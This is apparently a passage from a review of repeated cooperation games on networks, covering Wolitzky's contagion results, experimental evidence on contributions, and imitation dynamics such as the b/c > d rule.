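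Tolerating neighbours who never contribute takes patience. For example, if contributing costs 0.25 per neighbour and three patient players form a triangle, each is willing to contribute if δ is at least 0.25. If each is also linked to some players who never contribute, those links add to her cost and bring her nothing.

| Free riders per core player | Core player's cost | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
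| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

With a δ of 0.6, each core player can support two free riders, but a third would make her stop contributing. Each of the first two links to a free rider lowers her payoff by 0.25 and raises the free rider's by 1, so it raises the total payoff.

If the planner knows only how patience is distributed in the population, the best design is sometimes a set of isolated cliques (groups whose members are all linked to each other) and sometimes a set of groups with small overlaps. More links are not always better when patience varies, because they also connect patient players to people who will exploit them.

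### Goods that benefit everyone

A village school benefits the whole village, but a villager may see only what her neighbours do for it. Wolitzky also analyses such global goods, where each player benefits from everyone's contributions and monitoring is still local. Since defection spreads by one link per round, a contributor at distance t counts for δ^t in the formula:

x_i = Σ δ^t f(x_j),

where the sum now runs over all other players j, and t is j's distance from i.

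The analysis requires that players not learn about distant defections from their own payoffs. This is plausible for a school if its quality becomes visible only years later, when the pupils look for work. If villagers also had a noisy signal of the total contribution, grim trigger would still be an equilibrium, but other strategies might achieve more.

With the square-root benefit, the maximum contributions on a ring are as follows.

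| δ | 11 players | 101 players | 1,001 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 54.3 | 320.7 | 324.0 |
| 0.99 | 94.2 | 6,116.6 | 38,691 |
| Efficient amount | 25 | 2,500 | 250,000 |

On the ring, larger groups sustain larger contributions per person, but the increase soon levels off unless players are very patient. At δ = 0.5, the maximum barely changes once the group has 11 players, because any players further away would react too late to matter. The efficient amount keeps growing with group size, since each contribution benefits more people. If everyone saw everyone, the maximum would be (δ(n − 1))², where n is the number of players, and a δ of 0.5 would be enough to sustain the efficient amount in a group of any size. With 101 players and a δ of 0.9, that maximum is 8,100, compared with 320.7 on the ring.

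When all players are equally well observed, Wolitzky shows that a single number captures how well a network supports a global good. This number, the effective contagiousness, is

Σ δ^t × (expected number of players who have learned of a defection within t rounds),

counting the defector herself. At δ = 0.5, it is about 6 on a large ring and 102 when 101 players all see one another.

The effect of group size also depends on the type of good. If members share the benefit, so that each person's benefit from a contribution is proportional to 1/n, the contributions in the table are divided by n². At δ = 0.9, the maximum then falls from about 0.45 with 11 players to 0.03 with 101. Extra members help only if the share of the group that the news reaches grows with group size, and on a ring that share shrinks.

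For local goods, the maximum contribution does not depend on whether news of a defection spreads beyond the defector's neighbours, because she benefits only from her neighbours' contributions and they have already seen what she did. On a ring with δ = 0.5, the maximum is 1 whether there are five players or a thousand.

With a global good, a player may also gain by cutting a link. In a triangle with δ = 0.5, everyone contributes 1 and gets 1. If player 1 cuts her link with player 2, she still benefits from player 2's contribution, but player 2 would learn of a defection by her one round later than before. Her contribution falls to 0.65 and her payoff rises to 1.05. Player 3, now in the middle, contributes the most and gets only 0.81, and the total payoff falls from 3 to about 2.91. If the good were local, the same cut would lower player 1's payoff from 1 to 0.40. Central players contribute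 more to both kinds of good, but with a global good they can end up with lower payoffs than their neighbors.

### When cliques help

Ali and Miller (2013) study a network in which pairs of neighbours meet at random times, and a player can cheat one partner without the others seeing it. Partners agree on how much is at stake before deciding whether to cooperate, and higher stakes make cheating more tempting.

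News then has to travel from the victim to the cheat's other partners. Suppose six people form a ring and Ann cheats Bea. Ann's other neighbour learns that something is wrong only after four more meetings, which must happen in order round the ring. If the six form two triangles instead, with Ann and Bea in the same one, Bea only has to meet the third member of their triangle. On a tree, the news can reach Ann's other partners only through Ann.

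Ali and Miller find that cliques are best for this reason. If nobody can have more than d partners, no player on any network does better than the members of a clique of d + 1, among equilibria in which partners always cooperate unless someone has defected. Each extra partner also brings more opportunities to cooperate. Nava adds that if links become more costly as a player forms more of them, the best clique size may be smaller than the whole group.

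In Wolitzky's version with local goods, the ring of six and the two triangles do equally well, because both give everyone two neighbours.

### Will players report a defection?

Players can spread news of a defection faster by talking than by waiting for others to notice that contributions have stopped, but they may not want to. Under grim trigger, a player who has seen a defection stops contributing for good, so she no longer has any cooperation to protect. If the good is global, she has a reason to keep quiet, because she still benefits from the contributions of distant players who haven't heard the news.

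Lippert and Spagnolo (2011) studied this problem in networks where each pair of neighbours plays a separate game. They found that players have no incentive to report a defection if the punishment ends all cooperation, but they do if it is more forgiving. Innocent players then keep cooperating with one another and pass the news along until it reaches someone who benefits from punishing the defector. This communication supports more cooperation than contagion without communication.

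Punishing only defectors is not enough to make players report defections honestly. In later work, Ali and Miller considered permanent ostracism, in which players refuse to cooperate with known defectors and continue with everyone else. Suppose Ann and Bea cooperate at stakes so high that only the threat of losing other partners stops them from cheating each other. Ann then discovers that everyone except Bea has defected. If she tells Bea, the two have to lower their stakes to what they can sustain alone. If she says nothing, Bea accepts the usual high stakes and Ann can cheat her. Ann prefers to keep quiet and cheat, so the high stakes could not have been part of an equilibrium with honest reports.

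Permanent ostracism with voluntary reports therefore supports no more cooperation than each pair could sustain on its own. Temporary ostracism can support more if players are patient enough or the group is large enough. Ann expects the others to return, so she has more to lose by cheating Bea.

This argument depends on meetings being private. If everyone knew when two people had met, Ann's silence about a meeting would be suspicious, and she would have to disclose what happened.

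### Mistakes and forgiveness

Wolitzky's maximum assumes that nobody ever contributes too little by accident. On a ring of five where each player has a 1% chance of a lapse per round, the first lapse comes after about 20 rounds on average. With 100 players, the average is between one and two rounds. Under grim trigger, a single lapse eventually ends all contributions. Wolitzky considers this problem especially serious when the cost of contributing varies and is sometimes prohibitive.

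In a later survey, *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) points out that forgiveness reduces cooperation more when players can contribute any amount. In a game with a fixed contribution, patient players often have more incentive than they need, so milder punishments can still sustain cooperation. When players can contribute any amount, they are only just willing to make the largest contribution the group can sustain, so any softening of the punishments lowers that maximum.

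When a public coin toss can end all punishments, players behave as if δ were half as large. On the ring with δ = 0.5, this lowers the maximum contribution from 1 to 0.25 and each player's payoff from 1 to 0.75. With δ = 0.9, the maximum falls from 3.24 to 0.81, which is close to the efficient amount, so patient players lose almost nothing by being forgiving.

*Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) examines mistakes in a very large population where people meet random partners. Even when both partners cooperate, their project succeeds only with probability p. Others see a player's record of successes and failures, but not whose fault a failure was. The best strategies in the class the paper considers are a tolerant form of contagion. After a failure, a cooperator loses her good standing only with a certain probability, but the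 loss is permanent.

How well this works depends on the temptation to defect. Let mutual cooperation be worth 1 to each partner and let g be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator. If 90% of projects succeed and people stay in the population long enough, the average payoff can reach about 0.94 when g is 0.2 and 0.69 when g is 0.5. If the success rate drops to 88%, the achievable payoff falls only to 0.93 when g is 0.2, but to zero when g is 0.5.

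Payoffs also fall faster with noise in such a community than in a fixed partnership. In both, some cooperators lose their good standing through bad luck, but in a community their later partners also suffer failures and may lose their own standing. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are relatively better at supporting exchanges with low stakes. People in a network keep the same neighbours, so the comparison doesn't apply directly, but grim trigger similarly spreads the harm from a mistake to innocent players.

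### Large groups and noisy information

Without noise, a simple signal can support cooperation in a group of any size. If everyone learns after each round whether anybody defected, each player knows that her defection would change the signal, so she has as much reason to cooperate in a group of a thousand as in a group of ten.

In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) show that this breaks down if each player's action sometimes goes wrong independently of the others. In a large group, somebody almost always appears to have defected, and one more defection hardly changes what people see. For a given δ, the information needed to support cooperation therefore grows in proportion to the number of players. If the information per player is much smaller than 1 − δ, players do little more than maximize their payoff in the current round. This requirement is nearly exact, because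 a folk theorem holds with only slightly more information, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the group's size, when a public audit reveals the outcomes of randomly selected players.

Punishing everyone together works far worse. Suppose a group stops cooperating for a while whenever too few members appear to have contributed, and 10% of contributions fail by chance. If the threshold is near the expected number, one player's outcome determines whether punishment starts about 13% of the time in a group of 100 and 1.3% in a group of 10,000. The group is also punished about half of the time even if everyone cooperates. A lower threshold avoids these false alarms, but one player's outcome then almost never matters. To support cooperation this way, 1/(1 − δ) would have to grow exponentially with the size of the group.

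These results assume that everyone sees the same signal, so they apply most directly to a global good that people judge by its overall quality. On a network, each player's neighbours watch her separately, and total information grows with the group. Wolitzky observes that the difficulty in such settings is that the information is scattered among many people. This scattering matters less for local goods.

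Large groups may also include a few members who never cooperate, whatever the incentives. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves that this can rule out cooperation when anonymous players meet at random. Suppose each person has a small, independent chance of being someone who always defects. In a large population, one more such person makes almost no difference to how everyone else behaves, so an ordinary player can gain by always defecting too. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for voluntary public goods in large populations where some people never contribute, even if the group can identify contributors and reward them with money.

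If any two people meet only rarely, knowing one's partners is not enough to restore cooperation. Wolitzky argues that gossip can restore it, because when partners tell each other about everyone else's standing, the amount of information they exchange grows with the population.

On a fixed network, one person who never contributes does limited damage if everyone knows who she is. In a ring of six with δ = 0.5, the other five contribute as much as the players on the line of five. Her two neighbors' contributions fall from 1 to about 0.45, but the contribution of the player opposite her falls only to 0.90. If the others don't know about her in advance and use grim trigger, nobody contributes from round 3 on.

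## What people do in repeated network games

Researchers have had thousands of people play repeated contribution games in pairs, in groups and on networks. An experiment tests the theory of repeated games only if players would lose by contributing in a single round, keep the same neighbours, and don't know which round will be the last. In many public-goods experiments, players know the number of rounds in advance. Backward induction then rules out contributions, so the folk theorem cannot explain any that people make.

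The main rival explanation is conditional cooperation, a willingness to contribute as long as others do, even if this brings no later gain. A conditional cooperator can look just like a player who uses grim trigger, since both stop contributing when others stop. But a self-interested player who uses grim trigger contributes only to keep her neighbours contributing, so she has no reason to contribute in a round she knows is the last.

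### Known and uncertain endings

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 studies of the two-player prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In most of these studies, each round was followed by another with probability δ. Participants played several games in a row. The table gives the estimated share of people who cooperate in the first round of a game. The payoffs are equivalent to those of a linked pair with a cost of one third, for whom cooperation is an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/3.

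| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In their first game, people respond only weakly to the chance of another round, but by their fifteenth, that chance makes a difference of 61 percentage points. This probably explains why the earliest experiments, which gave participants little opportunity to learn, found small and inconsistent effects.

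Even experienced players do not always cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium. In the seventh game, across all payoffs, 14% of people cooperated in the first round when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49% did when it could. When δ was 0.9, cooperation was always an equilibrium, but the share who cooperated ranged from 30% to 87% depending on the payoffs.

Much of this variation depends on how likely a player's partner must be to use grim trigger for her to do better by using it too. For the payoffs in the table, this required probability falls from 50% at δ = 0.5 to 6% at δ = 0.895. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high rates of cooperation only where it is low.

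In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that end at random with games of a fixed length, to separate the effect of an uncertain end from that of a longer game. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that people cooperated significantly more when the end was uncertain, as the theory predicts.

The evidence from public-goods games is less clear. Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, put 180 students into fixed groups of four. Each student received five tokens per round and could keep each token for $1 or invest it, which paid $0.50 to every group member, including the investor. A third of the groups played six rounds and a third played 11, and these groups knew the length in advance. For the rest, a die roll after each round ended the game with a probability of one in six, which gives an expected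 length of six rounds.

A student who keeps a token gains $0.50 in that round. If the others then stop investing for good, she loses $1 per token in every later round. Grim trigger would therefore sustain full investment at any δ of at least 1/3, and the die set δ at 5/6.

| Average tokens invested, out of five | Six rounds, known | 11 rounds, known | Random end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2.67 | 2.53 | 2.60 |
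| Round 6 | 1.08 | 2.07 | 2.20 |
| Round 11 | – | 0.48 | 2.67 |

Over all rounds, students invested an average of 2.72 tokens when the end was random and 2.07 when it was not. Only three groups with a random end reached round 11, but Anderson and colleagues found no sign that the groups that lasted longer had been more generous from the start.

These results agree with the theory about the end of the game but not about its beginning. Backward induction predicts a difference between games with a known end and games with a random end from the first round on, but the students behaved alike for about five rounds. Those with a random end also invested only about half of their tokens, although an equilibrium could easily have sustained full investment. Under trigger strategies, a student's investment would depend on what her group had just done. Anderson and colleagues found such a link in the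 two treatments with a known end, but no significant link in the treatment with a random end, which is the only treatment where the theory predicts it.

Two earlier studies found no significant overall difference in contributions between games with a known end and games with an uncertain one. Tan and Wei (2014) compared ten known rounds with a 90% chance of continuing after each round, in groups of five. Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games*, compared five known rounds with an 80% chance of continuing, in groups of two or four. Their participants played 15 games, so inexperience cannot easily explain the result. In both studies, contributions fell more steeply towards a known end. An uncertain end therefore seems to prevent the final collapse in contributions more reliably than it raises contributions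 in earlier rounds.

### The same number of neighbours on different networks

Suri and Watts recruited players online for ten-round games on networks of 24 people, each with five neighbours. Players received ten points per round, and the experimenters multiplied each player's contribution and split it equally between her and her neighbours. The five networks ranged from four separate cliques of six players, where every pair of a player's neighbours was linked, to a random network, where only 9% of these pairs were linked.

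Over 23 games, average contributions declined in much the same way on all five networks. Wolitzky's formula for local goods would also lead us to expect similar contributions across the networks, since everyone had five neighbours. But the result doesn't confirm the formula, because all the participants had played before and would have known that the tenth round was the last, so the theory predicts no contributions on any network.

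An earlier experiment seemed to show that the shape of a network matters. In Cassar's (2007) *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, groups of 18 people played the prisoner's dilemma for 80 rounds, with four neighbours each on average. One network linked players to those nearest them on a ring, one was a small-world network made by redirecting a few of these links, and one was random. Cooperation was significantly lower on the small-world network. Suri and Watts object that groups that started with more cooperation tended to keep it, and that most of the difference was present in the first 20 rounds. Adding up all 80 rounds then makes a chance difference at the start look like strong evidence.

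In *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments*, Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007) compared neighbourhoods of different sizes and structures with groups that had no spatial structure. Spatial structure did not reliably raise cooperation, and people in some neighbourhoods cooperated less than people in the unstructured groups.

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They placed 625 people on a grid where everyone had four neighbours and 604 on an irregular network where people had between two and 16. On each link, a player earned 7 if both cooperated, 10 if she defected against a cooperator, and nothing if the other player defected. Each player chose one action for all her neighbours. Cooperation started at about 60% on both networks, soon dropped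 to about 40% and then fell slowly to about 30%.

This design comes closer to the theory, because the experimenters drew the number of rounds at random between 50 and 70 and players did not know it in advance. If everyone could see all actions, grim trigger would sustain full cooperation at a δ of 0.3. Backward induction would not rule out cooperation even if players knew that the game could not go beyond round 70, because with these payoffs a player whose neighbours all defect loses nothing by cooperating, so the single round has several equilibria. The low level of cooperation is consistent with the folk theorem, which also allows universal defection, but it shows that patience and repeated contact did not lead most people to a cooperative equilibrium.

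### When one neighbour covers the cost

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) found a network on which people kept contributing. Their game is almost exactly the local contribution game. Players sat on a ring, and each had the nearest two, four or six players as neighbours, half on each side. Contributing cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points.

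In the larger of two experiments, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds in groups of about 24, without being told how many rounds there would be. Dividing all payoffs by the benefit that one neighbour receives gives the cost X of the local contribution game. The table shows X and where contributions were stable in the second half of the game.

| Neighbours | Benefit of 20 | Benefit of 40 | Benefit of 60 |
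|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5, stable | 0.33, stable |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.67, stable |
| 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

Contributions held up when X was below 1 and continued to fall in the other six cases taken together. Rand and colleagues state this condition as a benefit-to-cost ratio greater than the number of neighbours. They took it from a model in which players imitate successful neighbours. For players who plan ahead, X below 1 means that a single contributing neighbour is enough to cover a player's cost.

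The grim-trigger condition does not predict this pattern. It requires a δ of X/d, which is 0.5, 0.25 or 0.17 depending on the benefit, whether a player has two, four or six neighbours. Yet with a benefit of 40, contributions were stable only among players with two neighbours. The collaborative equilibria of Dall'Asta and colleagues fit better, because an impatient contributor needs two conditional partners at a cost of 1 but only one at lower costs. Final-round contributions were indeed significantly lower at a cost of 1 than at lower costs.

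People contributed less when contributing cost more, whereas the typical share of contributors in collaborative equilibria rises with the cost. This suggests that the larger groups needed at high costs rarely form or survive. It does not refute the equilibrium result, which excludes the case where everyone defects.

Contributions also depended on keeping the same neighbours. When the experimenters shuffled everyone's position before each round, contributions declined even at costs below 1. They also declined with shuffling in a smaller experiment, in which 109 students each had two neighbours and played 50 rounds at a cost of 0.33. Repeated-game theory predicts this difference too, because players who cannot expect to meet the same neighbours again have little to gain from rewarding or punishing them. Rand and colleagues argue that repetition is not the whole explanation, because contributions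 declined at higher costs even when neighbours stayed the same. That decline is evidence that repetition is not always enough to sustain contributions, but it is consistent with cooperative equilibria being harder to reach at higher costs.

The condition may also explain most of the earlier failures. The table compares the experiments using the ratios that Rand and colleagues calculated.

| Experiment | Neighbours | Benefit-to-cost ratio | Result |
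|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and Watts | 5 | 2.67 | Decline on all five networks |
| Cassar | 4 on average | 4 | No convincing effect of network shape |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel | 4 or 10 | 5 | No reliable gain from spatial structure |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 4, or 2 to 16 | 5.67 | Decline to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | Stable if the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours |

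Two of the experiments at least partly met the condition and still found no stable cooperation. Rand and colleagues point out that Kirchkamp and Nagel did not tell participants the payoffs, which may have led them to experiment, and that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, with high-school students. These explanations are reasonable, but Rand and colleagues offered them after the results were known. The Gracia-Lázaro experiment is hard to dismiss because it had 625 players on a grid, and nobody in these studies has repeated it with older players.

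### Why results on density conflict

Dall'Asta and colleagues cite experiments in which well-connected groups sustained contributions more easily than sparsely connected ones. But in the experiment by Rand and colleagues, players with fewer neighbours did better at a given benefit. These results need not contradict each other, because they depend on how the cost changes when a player gains a neighbour.

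In the local contribution game, a contribution costs the same however many people it reaches. With a cost of 20 points and a benefit of 40, a player with two neighbours needs a δ of 0.25 under grim trigger, and one with four neighbours needs only 0.125. Rand and colleagues instead charged 10 points per neighbour, so a player with four neighbours paid 40 points and still needed 0.25. This removes the theoretical advantage of having more neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also had players pay separately on each link, and Suri and Watts gave everyone five neighbours. None of these experiments tests whether extra links help when the cost stays fixed.

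Having more partners seems to make cooperation harder when it brings no financial advantage. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied the number of players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma while holding constant the payoffs from full cooperation, full defection and a single deviation. The lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium therefore did not change, but people cooperated less in larger groups.

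One plausible reason is that a player has to trust more people. If each neighbour independently has an 80% chance of contributing, the chance that all of them contribute is 64% with two neighbours but 26% with six. A player who keeps contributing only if every neighbour does will soon stop in the larger neighbourhood. Density may thus help cooperation by giving players more to lose, and hurt it by making them less sure that their neighbours will contribute. Which effect is stronger would depend on the cost of reaching another neighbour.

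### Do central players contribute more?

Wolitzky's theory predicts that central players contribute more in repeated play. Dall'Asta and colleagues cite experiments on stars in which the centre contributed more than the leaves. But Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no significant relation between cooperation and the number of neighbours, which ranged from two to 16. Few of their players had many neighbours, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their payoffs also meant that well-connected players gave up more by cooperating. Under grim trigger, everyone needed the same δ of 0.3, so there was little reason to expect hubs to cooperate more.

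van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram (2013), in *Superstars Need Social Benefits*, studied central players in a version of the effort game where people choose their own links. Their 156 participants played in fixed groups of four or eight for 50 rounds and knew the number of rounds. A player could buy units of a good for 22 to 29 points each, depending on her role, or pay 20 points for a link that gave her access to another player's units. Access to one unit was worth 50 points, two were worth 80, three 90 and four 94. In about half of the groups, players also received 12 points for every link that somebody else made to them. The experimenters call these payments social benefits and compare them to the status that a programmer gains when others use her code.

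In one single-round equilibrium, a central player buys two units and everyone else links to her. In a group of eight, the total payoff is highest if she buys four. The table gives the payoffs in such a group when the central player has the lowest cost.

| | Centre buys two units | Centre buys four units |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, with social benefits | 120 | 90 |
| Centre, without social benefits | 36 | 6 |
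| Each other player | 60 | 74 |

With social benefits, the player at the centre would gain 30 points in a round by buying two units instead of four. But the others can respond by making somebody else the centre, which would leave her with 60 points in an equilibrium where the new centre buys two units. This threat works until the second-to-last round, even though players know when the game ends, because the one-round game has several equilibria. Without social benefits, the centre earns less than the others, so losing her position would not punish her.

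The results match this account well. With social benefits, four of the six groups of eight settled on a star whose centre bought more than two units. In most groups, several people had first competed to be the centre by buying large amounts. Three of the four centres then cut back to two units or fewer in the final round. Altruism or guilt would not explain this drop, because the other players benefited from the extra units as much in the final round as before. In groups of four, a centre who bought three units would earn less than an ordinary player in the single-round equilibrium, and no group settled on such a star. Without social benefits, only three of 13 groups settled on any stable network.

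This is good evidence that people can use a threat to sustain extra contributions, but it comes from only four groups. The threat is also easier to carry out than in the local contribution game, because a dissatisfied player can move her link to someone else at no extra cost. A leaf on a fixed star can punish the centre only by withholding her own contribution.

### Knowing who shares

Under local monitoring, players see which neighbour has stopped contributing. In *Resource Sharing on Endogenous Networks*, Solimine and Boosey (2022) tested how much this knowledge matters. In each round, players in fixed groups of four received 20 tokens and decided how many to share and with whom. The experimenters multiplied the shared tokens by 1.6 and divided them equally among the giver and the people she had chosen.

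All groups first played 15 rounds in which players learned only how much they had received in total, and then played another 15. In five sessions, players now also learned how much each person had given them, while in the other three nothing changed. The three unchanged sessions let the experimenters separate the effect of information from that of practice.

When a player shares a token with one person, the giver loses 0.2 tokens and the recipient gains 0.8. When a player shares it with all three others, the giver loses 0.6 and each recipient gains 0.4. If everyone shares everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens, whether the group splits into two pairs or all four share with one another. But a player who stops sharing while the others continue immediately gains 4 tokens in a pair and 12 when all four share. With an uncertain end, grim trigger would therefore require a δ of 0.25 in a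 pair and 0.5 when all four share.

Players can form such pairs more easily if they know who is sharing with them. Solimine and Boosey found that this information improved efficiency, and that players used it to direct their sharing towards people who had shared with them. Players also continued to share more after receiving more, even with people who had not given it to them. If players knew that each part had 15 rounds, backward induction would predict no sharing with or without the information. In that case, the experiment shows that information helps reciprocal people find one another, not that it makes punishment credible among selfish ones.

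Information may also change how the same person behaves. Boosey (2013) had people play a repeated public-goods game on a circle and varied what they learned about others between rounds. Many switched between free riding, conditional cooperation and unconditional giving when the information changed. The proportion of conditional cooperators in one experiment may therefore not be a fixed feature of the population.

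### Reciprocity or self-interest?

To test for conditional cooperation directly, Suri and Watts replaced four of the 24 players with programs that contributed everything or nothing in every round. The other players did not know this. Almost every human player had exactly one program as a neighbour. People contributed more when the programs contributed and less when they did not. This reciprocity may explain why clustering did not raise average contributions, since linked neighbours behaved more alike both in contributing and in stopping.

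In another set of games, the experimenters placed contributing programs next to each other. People with two such neighbours contributed more than people with none but less than people with one, so some apparently free-rode when their neighbours were very generous. People two links away contributed no more than usual, so contributions did not spread measurably beyond direct neighbours. Contagion in the theory requires defection to spread further, and these games do not show whether it would.

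Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found a more specific pattern, which they call moody conditional cooperation. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did, and if anything were less likely to. People's choices did not depend on how much their neighbours earned. Over time, a small but steady stream of people stopped cooperating almost entirely, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues compare to a looser form of grim trigger.

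A minority of conditional cooperators can also give selfish players a reason to contribute until shortly before the end of a game. Suppose a selfish player on a ring is in the second-to-last round. She believes that each of her two neighbours is, with probability q, a conditional cooperator who will contribute in the last round only if she contributes now. Contributing costs her 0.5 and brings her 2q on average, so she contributes if q is above 0.25 and stops in the last round.

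This mixture would produce the usual pattern in games with a known end, where contributions are substantial at first and fall steeply in the final rounds. It would also explain why contributions do not quite reach zero. In the 11-round games of Anderson and colleagues, students still invested about 10% of their tokens in the last round, when no selfish player would invest anything. But confusion or simple generosity could also explain a remainder of this size.

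### Contributors to Wikipedia

Outside the laboratory, people rarely know which round will be the last, which removes one obstacle to testing the theory. van Leeuwen and colleagues discuss two field studies of Wikipedia, where a small number of volunteers write most of the articles. Zhang and Zhu (2011) used the Chinese government's repeated blocking of Chinese Wikipedia in mainland China to study group size, and found that people contributed more when the group was larger. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) studied "barnstars", informal awards that contributors give one another, and found that receiving one led people to contribute more.

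Van Leeuwen and colleagues see both results as consistent with their experiment, in which central players contributed most when they had a large audience and received something for each link. The studies are good evidence that an audience and recognition matter, because they use real contributors doing unpaid work and because the blocks changed group size for reasons that had little to do with any one contributor's enthusiasm.

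The effects of awards on Wikipedia contributors are weaker evidence for the informal enforcement that repeated-game theory describes. A contributor might work harder after an award because she expects more awards, because she is grateful, or because she now thinks the work is valuable. Only the first reason depends on the future. Wikipedia also benefits everyone who reads it, not just a contributor's neighbours, and a volunteer who stops writing can still read it. Researchers looking for trigger strategies there would need to know who observes whom, and whether people stop contributing after a particular collaborator has stopped.

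## Players that imitate or learn instead of planning ahead

A player who uses grim trigger foresees her neighbours' reaction and weighs what she saves now by not contributing against what she will lose later. Many players follow simpler rules, such as a farmer who copies the neighbour with the best harvest or a learning program that repeats whatever has given it high payoffs so far. Contributions can spread among these players too, but patience matters less or not at all, and a network that helps players who plan ahead may not help those who imitate or learn.

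### A rule for players who copy

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation*, studied players who take no account of history. Each one always contributes or always defects until she copies somebody else. A contributor pays c for each of her d neighbours, and each neighbour receives b. At every step, a random player drops her behaviour and adopts that of a neighbour, with a slight preference for neighbours who have higher payoffs. Contributing spreads if

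b/c > d,

so the benefit-to-cost ratio has to exceed the number of neighbours. "Spreads" means that a single contributor among defectors has a better chance of eventually converting everyone than she would have if payoffs made no difference. The rule holds for large networks where everyone has the same degree and payoffs have only a weak influence on copying.

The ring shows where the rule comes from. Players copy only their neighbours, so contributors on a ring form a block. Suppose the last contributor in the block is about to copy a neighbour. Her inner neighbour contributes and receives b from both sides, for a payoff of 2b − 2c. Her outer neighbour defects and receives b from her alone. The contributing neighbour has the higher payoff if b is more than 2c. The condition is the same when the first defector outside the block is about to copy a neighbour, because her contributing neighbour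 gets b − 2c and her defecting neighbour gets 0.

When players have more neighbours, the calculation uses averages. Copying clusters players who make the same choice, so a contributor has on average one more contributing neighbour than the defector who competes with her to be copied. That extra neighbour gives her a benefit of b, while contributing costs her cd.

The rule depends on how players copy. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* lists two other versions. If the player who reconsiders also includes her own behaviour among those she might copy, the ratio has to exceed d + 2. If a successful player is chosen first and passes her behaviour to a random neighbour, defection always prevails. On a ring, this second version makes a contributor at the boundary compete directly with the defector next to her. The contributor gets b − 2c, while the defector gets b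 because the contributor helps her. In the original version, the two competitors are on either side of the player who copies, so neither helps the other.

*Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* finds that when degrees differ, the average degree replaces d in large networks where all players reconsider equally often. The required ratio falls below the average degree if well-connected players reconsider less often than their neighbours. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) found in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* that a single contributor is more likely to convert the population if she has many neighbours.

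### Why copying seems to favour sparse networks

If b is 3 and c is 1, contributing spreads on a ring but not on a network where everyone has four neighbours, whereas grim trigger sustains it on both if δ is at least 1/3. This contrast depends partly on how the cost is counted. The rule for contributing to spread is b > cd, where d is the number of neighbours each player has and cd is her total cost. In the local contribution game, a player incurs a single cost X, however many neighbours she has. With b equal to 1, X replaces cd and the rule becomes X < 1 for every d.

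| | One cost X for all neighbours | A cost c for each neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | δ ≥ X/d, easier with more neighbours | δ ≥ c/b, no effect |
| Copying a neighbour | X < 1, no effect | b/c > d, harder |
| Copying, own behaviour included | X < d/(d + 2), slightly easier | b/c > d + 2, harder |

In both columns, extra neighbours encourage contributing more when players plan ahead than when they copy. A planner considers that she could lose every neighbour's contribution. Among players who copy, a contributor has to do better than a nearby defector, who also receives contributions from her own neighbours. The contributor's only advantage is that she has one more contributing neighbour than the defector, whether she has two neighbours or ten.

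The copying rule determines which behaviour becomes more common, while the condition on δ determines whether anyone would want to abandon a plan that everybody already follows. On a ring with a cost of 1.5 and a δ of 0.9, grim trigger sustains full contribution, but contributing would not spread by copying. With a cost of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, contributing can spread when players copy a neighbour, although players who planned ahead would all defect.

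Rand and colleagues found stable contributions among people in three cases. In two of them, the ratio was exactly d + 2, and at that ratio the version that counts a player's own behaviour gives contributors no advantage.

### Copying around a circle

In a model that Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked introduced in 1998, players are arranged on a circle. Each player compares the average payoffs of the contributors and the defectors among herself and her two neighbours, then adopts the behaviour with the higher average.

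Suppose the cost is 0.4 and three contributors in a row are surrounded by defectors. The middle contributor gets 1.6 and the outer two get 0.6 each. The defectors next to them get 1, and those further away get 0. A defector beside the block sees an average payoff of 0.5 for defecting and 0.6 for contributing, so she switches. The contributor next to her sees 1.1 for contributing and 1 for defecting, so she keeps contributing. The block grows by one player on each side. At a cost of 0.6 both comparisons reverse and the block shrinks. The threshold between growing and shrinking is 0.5, which equals d/(d + 2) on a ring, where d = 2.

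A block of only two contributors soon disappears, whatever contributing costs, because neither has a neighbour who does well by contributing. Two adjacent defectors between long blocks of contributors don't switch, because they get 1 each, which is more than the contributors next to them get. If every such pair has at least three contributors on each side, nobody switches, and at least 60% of the players contribute.

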